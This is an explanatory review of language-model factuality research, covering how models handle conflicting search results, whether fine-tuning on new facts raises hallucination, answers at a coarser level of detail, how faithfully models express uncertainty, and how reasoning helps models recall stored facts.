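The example comes from Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, on which Aharoni was fifth of nine authors. They collected 458 questions, with about nine search results for each, and had trained annotators sort them into five categories. Each category calls for a different response:

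- If the sources agree, the model should answer plainly.
- If they give different but compatible answers, it should combine them.
- If they reflect a real dispute, it should present the different sides neutrally.
- If some are out of date, it should prefer the newest.
- If some are wrong, it should ignore them.

The last category had only five questions, so the study can say little about misinformation.

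With an ordinary prompt, the search results supported 90% to 99% of the models' factual sentences, but only 59% to 68% of responses handled the conflict in the expected way. Real disputes were the hardest, with the best model handling 36% of them properly. Typical errors were giving only one side or strongly favouring it.

Giving the models the category of each question raised the overall figure by 24 points on average, to between 88% and 91%. They could evidently write a suitable response when given the kind of conflict. Identifying it was harder, and the best model chose the right category only 65% of the time. Having each model name the category before answering still raised the figure by nine points on average.

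Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models tested, also judged all the responses. In a check of 100 responses, its judgments matched people's 89% of the time. That is good enough to trust the 24-point gain, but not differences of a few points between models.

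## Experiments on what models know and how they express doubt

The checkers in *TRUE* compare a text with its source. When a model answers from memory, there is no source, so researchers who want to explain its mistakes first need to find out what it knows. They usually ask it the same question many times and see how often the answer is right. Several of Aharoni's papers since 2024 rely on this method.

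### Fine-tuning on new facts

Language models get most of their knowledge from *pre-training* on huge amounts of text. Developers then *fine-tune* them on a much smaller set of examples, some of which may contain facts that are new to the model. Several researchers, including Yoav Goldberg, had suggested that this could teach a model to make things up, because it learns to state facts it has no grounds for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, on which Aharoni was the third of seven authors.

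They used PaLM 2-S, a medium-sized Google model, and short questions built from the Wikidata database, such as "Where is Paris located?" They asked the model each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt they collected one "top" answer, made from the most likely word at each step, and 16 answers generated with some randomness. They then sorted the questions into four categories by which of these 170 answers were correct.

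The last two columns of the table show test accuracy after fine-tuning on questions from only one category, with training sets of equal size. Training stopped either when accuracy on separate development questions peaked or after 50 passes through the data.

| Category | Correct answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
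| HighlyKnown | All top answers | 24% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Some top answers | 23% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | No top answers, some random ones | 17% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | None | 36% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

In the main experiment, the researchers kept the training set the same size and varied the share of Unknown facts in it. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned before this training. Lower test accuracy therefore meant more hallucination, in the sense of false answers.

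The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. When accuracy peaked, after five to ten passes, it had learned most of the known facts in the training set but few of the Unknown ones. As it went on to learn those, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

Here *K* and *U* are the known and Unknown examples learned so far, each as a fraction of the training set. Suppose half the examples are Unknown. The equation gives 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned the Unknown half too.

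The line accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, but its estimates can be off by a few percentage points. The model's actual accuracy was 38.8% after fully learning the half-and-half set and 25.8% after learning a set of only Unknown facts, compared with the equation's estimate of 28.6% for the Unknown-only set.

A larger share of Unknown facts also means fewer known ones, which alone could have caused the fall in accuracy. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples and trained on the rest. With early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference, but after 50 passes the smaller set gave better results, so the Unknown facts harmed accuracy once the model had learned them. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data.

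The model became less able to answer questions it had previously answered reliably. After it was trained on Unknown facts alone, its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Early stopping avoids most of this loss, but it's harder when one training run covers many tasks whose accuracy peaks at different times.

The experiment used a single model and questions with short answers, so it left open whether other models behave the same way and what happens in longer texts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, a team that did not include Aharoni, later found the same effect in versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026). Accuracy on well-known facts fell by about 15 points as the models learned new facts, but held steady when the training set had none. The team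 cut the drop to about two points by penalising the model when its predictions drifted from those of an earlier copy of itself, and the model still learned almost as many new facts.

However, Kaplan and colleagues disagree with the 2024 paper about the cause. That paper suggested that the model picks up a habit of answering without grounds, while they think new facts mostly interfere with stored facts about similar names. They taught a model that invented places were in real countries. Learning a million names that looked real, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), cut accuracy on known facts by 39 points, but the loss was never more than four points when the names were codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

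A general habit of guessing should have formed in both cases, so this is good evidence against the simplest version of the 2024 explanation. A narrower habit might still fit the results, since a model could learn to guess about things that look like place names but not about codes. The invented facts were also all of one kind, so the experiment doesn't explain why new facts in the 2024 study also hurt answers to unrelated kinds of question.

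### Giving a less precise answer

In a further test, Gekhman and colleagues trained the model to decline some questions by replacing the answers to the Unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and additional training no longer reduced that accuracy. But it answered only about 36% of all the test questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model that always answered.

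A model often knows part of an answer. When asked when the economist Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958 on different attempts. All three dates are wrong, but the year is right. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) argue that standard tests miss such knowledge because they accept only the most specific answer. For example, "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers to the question of when Barack Obama was born.

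Their test, GRANOLA, has 12,452 questions with about three correct answers each, ordered from most to least specific. A language model wrote the less specific answers using short descriptions from Wikidata. In a check of 358 answers, the researchers found no factual errors, though some answers were too vague to be useful or out of order. A response counts as accurate if it matches any of the listed answers. A separate score for informativeness gives full credit for the most specific answer and progressively less for the others.

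The three also proposed DRAG, a method for producing answers at the right level of detail. It samples several responses and has a language model state what they have in common, which for Bils would be "1958". If the responses share nothing useful, DRAG outputs "I don't know".

Counting coarse answers as correct, rather than only the finest, raised accuracy by nearly 20 points with DRAG and by about five points with ordinary answers. These figures compare two ways of marking the same responses, so they overstate how much DRAG improves on ordinary answers. The smaller of the two PaLM 2 models tested got half of its ordinary answers wrong even when coarse ones counted. With DRAG, it got 35–37% wrong and declined to answer 7%, so about 57% were right, roughly seven points more than with ordinary answers.

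Under the lenient marking, DRAG's accuracy levelled off for obscure people and places instead of falling steeply. Yona and colleagues conclude that models know something about rare subjects, only in less detail. They also point out that coarse answers are easier to guess, such as "Russia" for someone with a Russian-sounding name. Their test can't separate such guesses from knowledge.

### Matching words to confidence

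A model can also keep the specific answer and indicate its confidence. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) begins from the position that models "should be capable of expressing their intrinsic uncertainty in natural language". This is one of the few general statements Aharoni has co-written about how models should behave.

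The paper scores a response by comparing two numbers between 0 and 1 for each claim in it. *Decisiveness* is how likely a reader would think the claim is, going only by the wording. *Confidence* is how consistently the model makes the claim. To measure it, the researchers ask the question 20 more times and subtract the share of contradicting answers from 1. The score is then:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

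Suppose a model states without hedging that Obama was born in 1961, so decisiveness is 1, but eight of the 20 further answers give another year. Confidence is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6, and faithfulness is 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. If the model had written "I think it was 1961", and readers took that to mean a 70% chance, the score would be 0.9. Too much hedging also lowers the score, so a phrase that conveyed only a 10% chance would score 0.5.

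The measure says nothing about truth. A model that gives the same wrong year 21 times, without hedging, scores a perfect 1.

To compare models, Yona and colleagues averaged the scores within each of ten confidence bands and gave each band equal weight. A model that always sounds certain therefore scores about 0.5. The table shows results for the two strongest of the five models on PopQA, whose questions are often about obscure subjects, and Natural Questions, whose questions come from real users.

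| Prompt | Gemini Ultra, PopQA | Gemini Ultra, Natural Questions | GPT-4, PopQA | GPT-4, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Request to hedge when unsure | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| The same, with examples | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Without a special prompt, no model hedged, even when its answers varied a lot. When asked to hedge, the models sometimes did, but their hedges had little relation to their confidence. Adding examples to the prompt helped GPT-4 on PopQA but eliminated Gemini Ultra's gain there, so the 0.70 looks more like a lucky combination than a method developers could rely on.

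Later researchers have used the score. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), for example, uses it to evaluate models trained to hedge. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Gani, Meskin and colleagues applied a modified version to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The team measured the confidence behind each step in three ways, using repeated sampling, the probabilities of the words, and the network's internal states.

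The models' wording still matched their confidence poorly, and training a model to reason didn't fix this. But the three methods of measuring confidence gave different results for the same text. A small DeepSeek model averaged 0.66 by sampling and 0.78 by word probabilities. It scored lower than the larger QwQ-32B by sampling but higher by the other two methods. This is also a problem for the 2024 results, which rely on sampling alone. The finding that models never hedged without a special prompt is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on how confidence is measured.

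Yona and Geva have since gone further without Aharoni. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose that "hallucination" should mean a confident error. They argue that models can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to refuse only the wrong ones. In their simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by refusing to answer meant giving up 52% of the correct answers, which hedging would keep. Under their definition, though, a model could hallucinate less without getting any more answers right, so users would still need to know its overall error rate.

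### Reasoning as an aid to memory

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps models answer even questions with no steps to work through, such as "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?", and investigated why.

They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, each with reasoning on and off. A model's stored facts are the same in both modes, so the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, the Wikidata-based collection used in the fine-tuning experiment. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and counted the questions each model got right at least once. Reasoning raised this count for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

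Success over many attempts can come from guessing, as Yona, Honovich and colleagues warned in *Keep Guessing?* (2024), on which Aharoni was the last of four authors. They found that listing the most common answers in a dataset's training questions could beat repeated sampling, including on EntityQuestions given enough attempts. *Thinking to Recall* reduces this risk by using only four kinds of question from EntityQuestions, all with many possible answers, such as who wrote a given book.

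One possible reason for the benefit is that a model does more computation with every word it writes. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's working, called its *trace*, with the sentence "Let me think," repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 0.206 with reasoning off to 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length of the filler mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, results got worse when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

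The other explanation is that recalling related facts leads the model to the answer. To test this, the researchers had a language model extract the facts from each trace and remove any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. With reasoning off, Gemini did better when given the remaining facts as context than when given filler of the same length. On a question about a king of Nepal, it correctly named Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when given filler. The facts still helped more than filler, though by a smaller margin, when the team removed every fact that mentioned the answer at all.

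The paper attributes most of the benefit of reasoning to recalled facts. This conclusion is based on results over many attempts and is less clear for a single attempt. With full reasoning, Gemini's single-attempt accuracy was 0.279 on nearly the same SimpleQA-Verified questions, so filler alone produced about three-quarters of the gain.

#### When the recalled facts are false

The facts a model recalls can be wrong. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check every extracted fact in 100 traces per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces whose facts were all correct led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

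Hard questions could explain this difference, because they may produce more false facts and more wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten clean traces and ten traces with false facts. They plotted each question's success rate after clean traces against its rate after traces with false facts. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

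This accounts for the difficulty of the question but doesn't prove that false facts cause wrong answers. The model may already be heading for a wrong answer on a given attempt and produce false facts that fit it. A direct test would change one fact in a trace from true to false and have the model answer again. A success rate based on ten traces is also imprecise, and imprecision in the clean-trace rates pulls the slope below 1 even if false facts have no effect, which could account for part of the gap. The fact-checking may be good, but the team verified only 20 of its labels by hand, all of which were right.

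The researchers also estimated how much a system could gain by choosing which of its traces to use. Using only traces that contain facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and using only those whose facts were all correct would raise it to 31.3%. They simulated this with answers they already had and left out questions that had no suitable traces. A working system would have to search the web to check the facts, and the same search could often find the answer. The researchers also suggest rewarding traces with correct facts during training, which may be more practical.

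### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

*Thinking to Recall* suggests that models store facts they can't easily produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common this is. Aharoni didn't co-write the second paper, but Gekhman and Eran Ofek co-wrote both, so the two aren't fully independent.

The team tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model was usually right on four questions about it without the passage. Two questions asked about the fact in one direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two in the other, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

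GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they couldn't recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Reasoning cut this to 11–12%. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and a much smaller share of those that weren't stored. This supports the idea that reasoning helps models recall facts they have already stored. The study doesn't test how reasoning does this, but *Thinking to Recall* addresses that question.

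The gap between storage and recall partly reflects how the terms were defined, because a fact needed only one success to count as stored but four to count as "known". The passages, about 100 words long, may also have helped models guess, although the team tried to exclude easily guessed facts.

Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read Wikipedia pages, close to the 99.5% for the most-read. Without reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. The GRANOLA paper had attributed errors about obscure subjects to a lack of detailed knowledge. In these newer models, the details often seem to be stored but hard to recall.

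The same doubt applies to the "Unknown" facts in the fine-tuning experiment. Gekhman and colleagues classed a fact as Unknown if PaLM 2-S never produced it in 170 answers. After fine-tuning on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. The facts were therefore very hard to retrieve, but the model may still have stored some of them.
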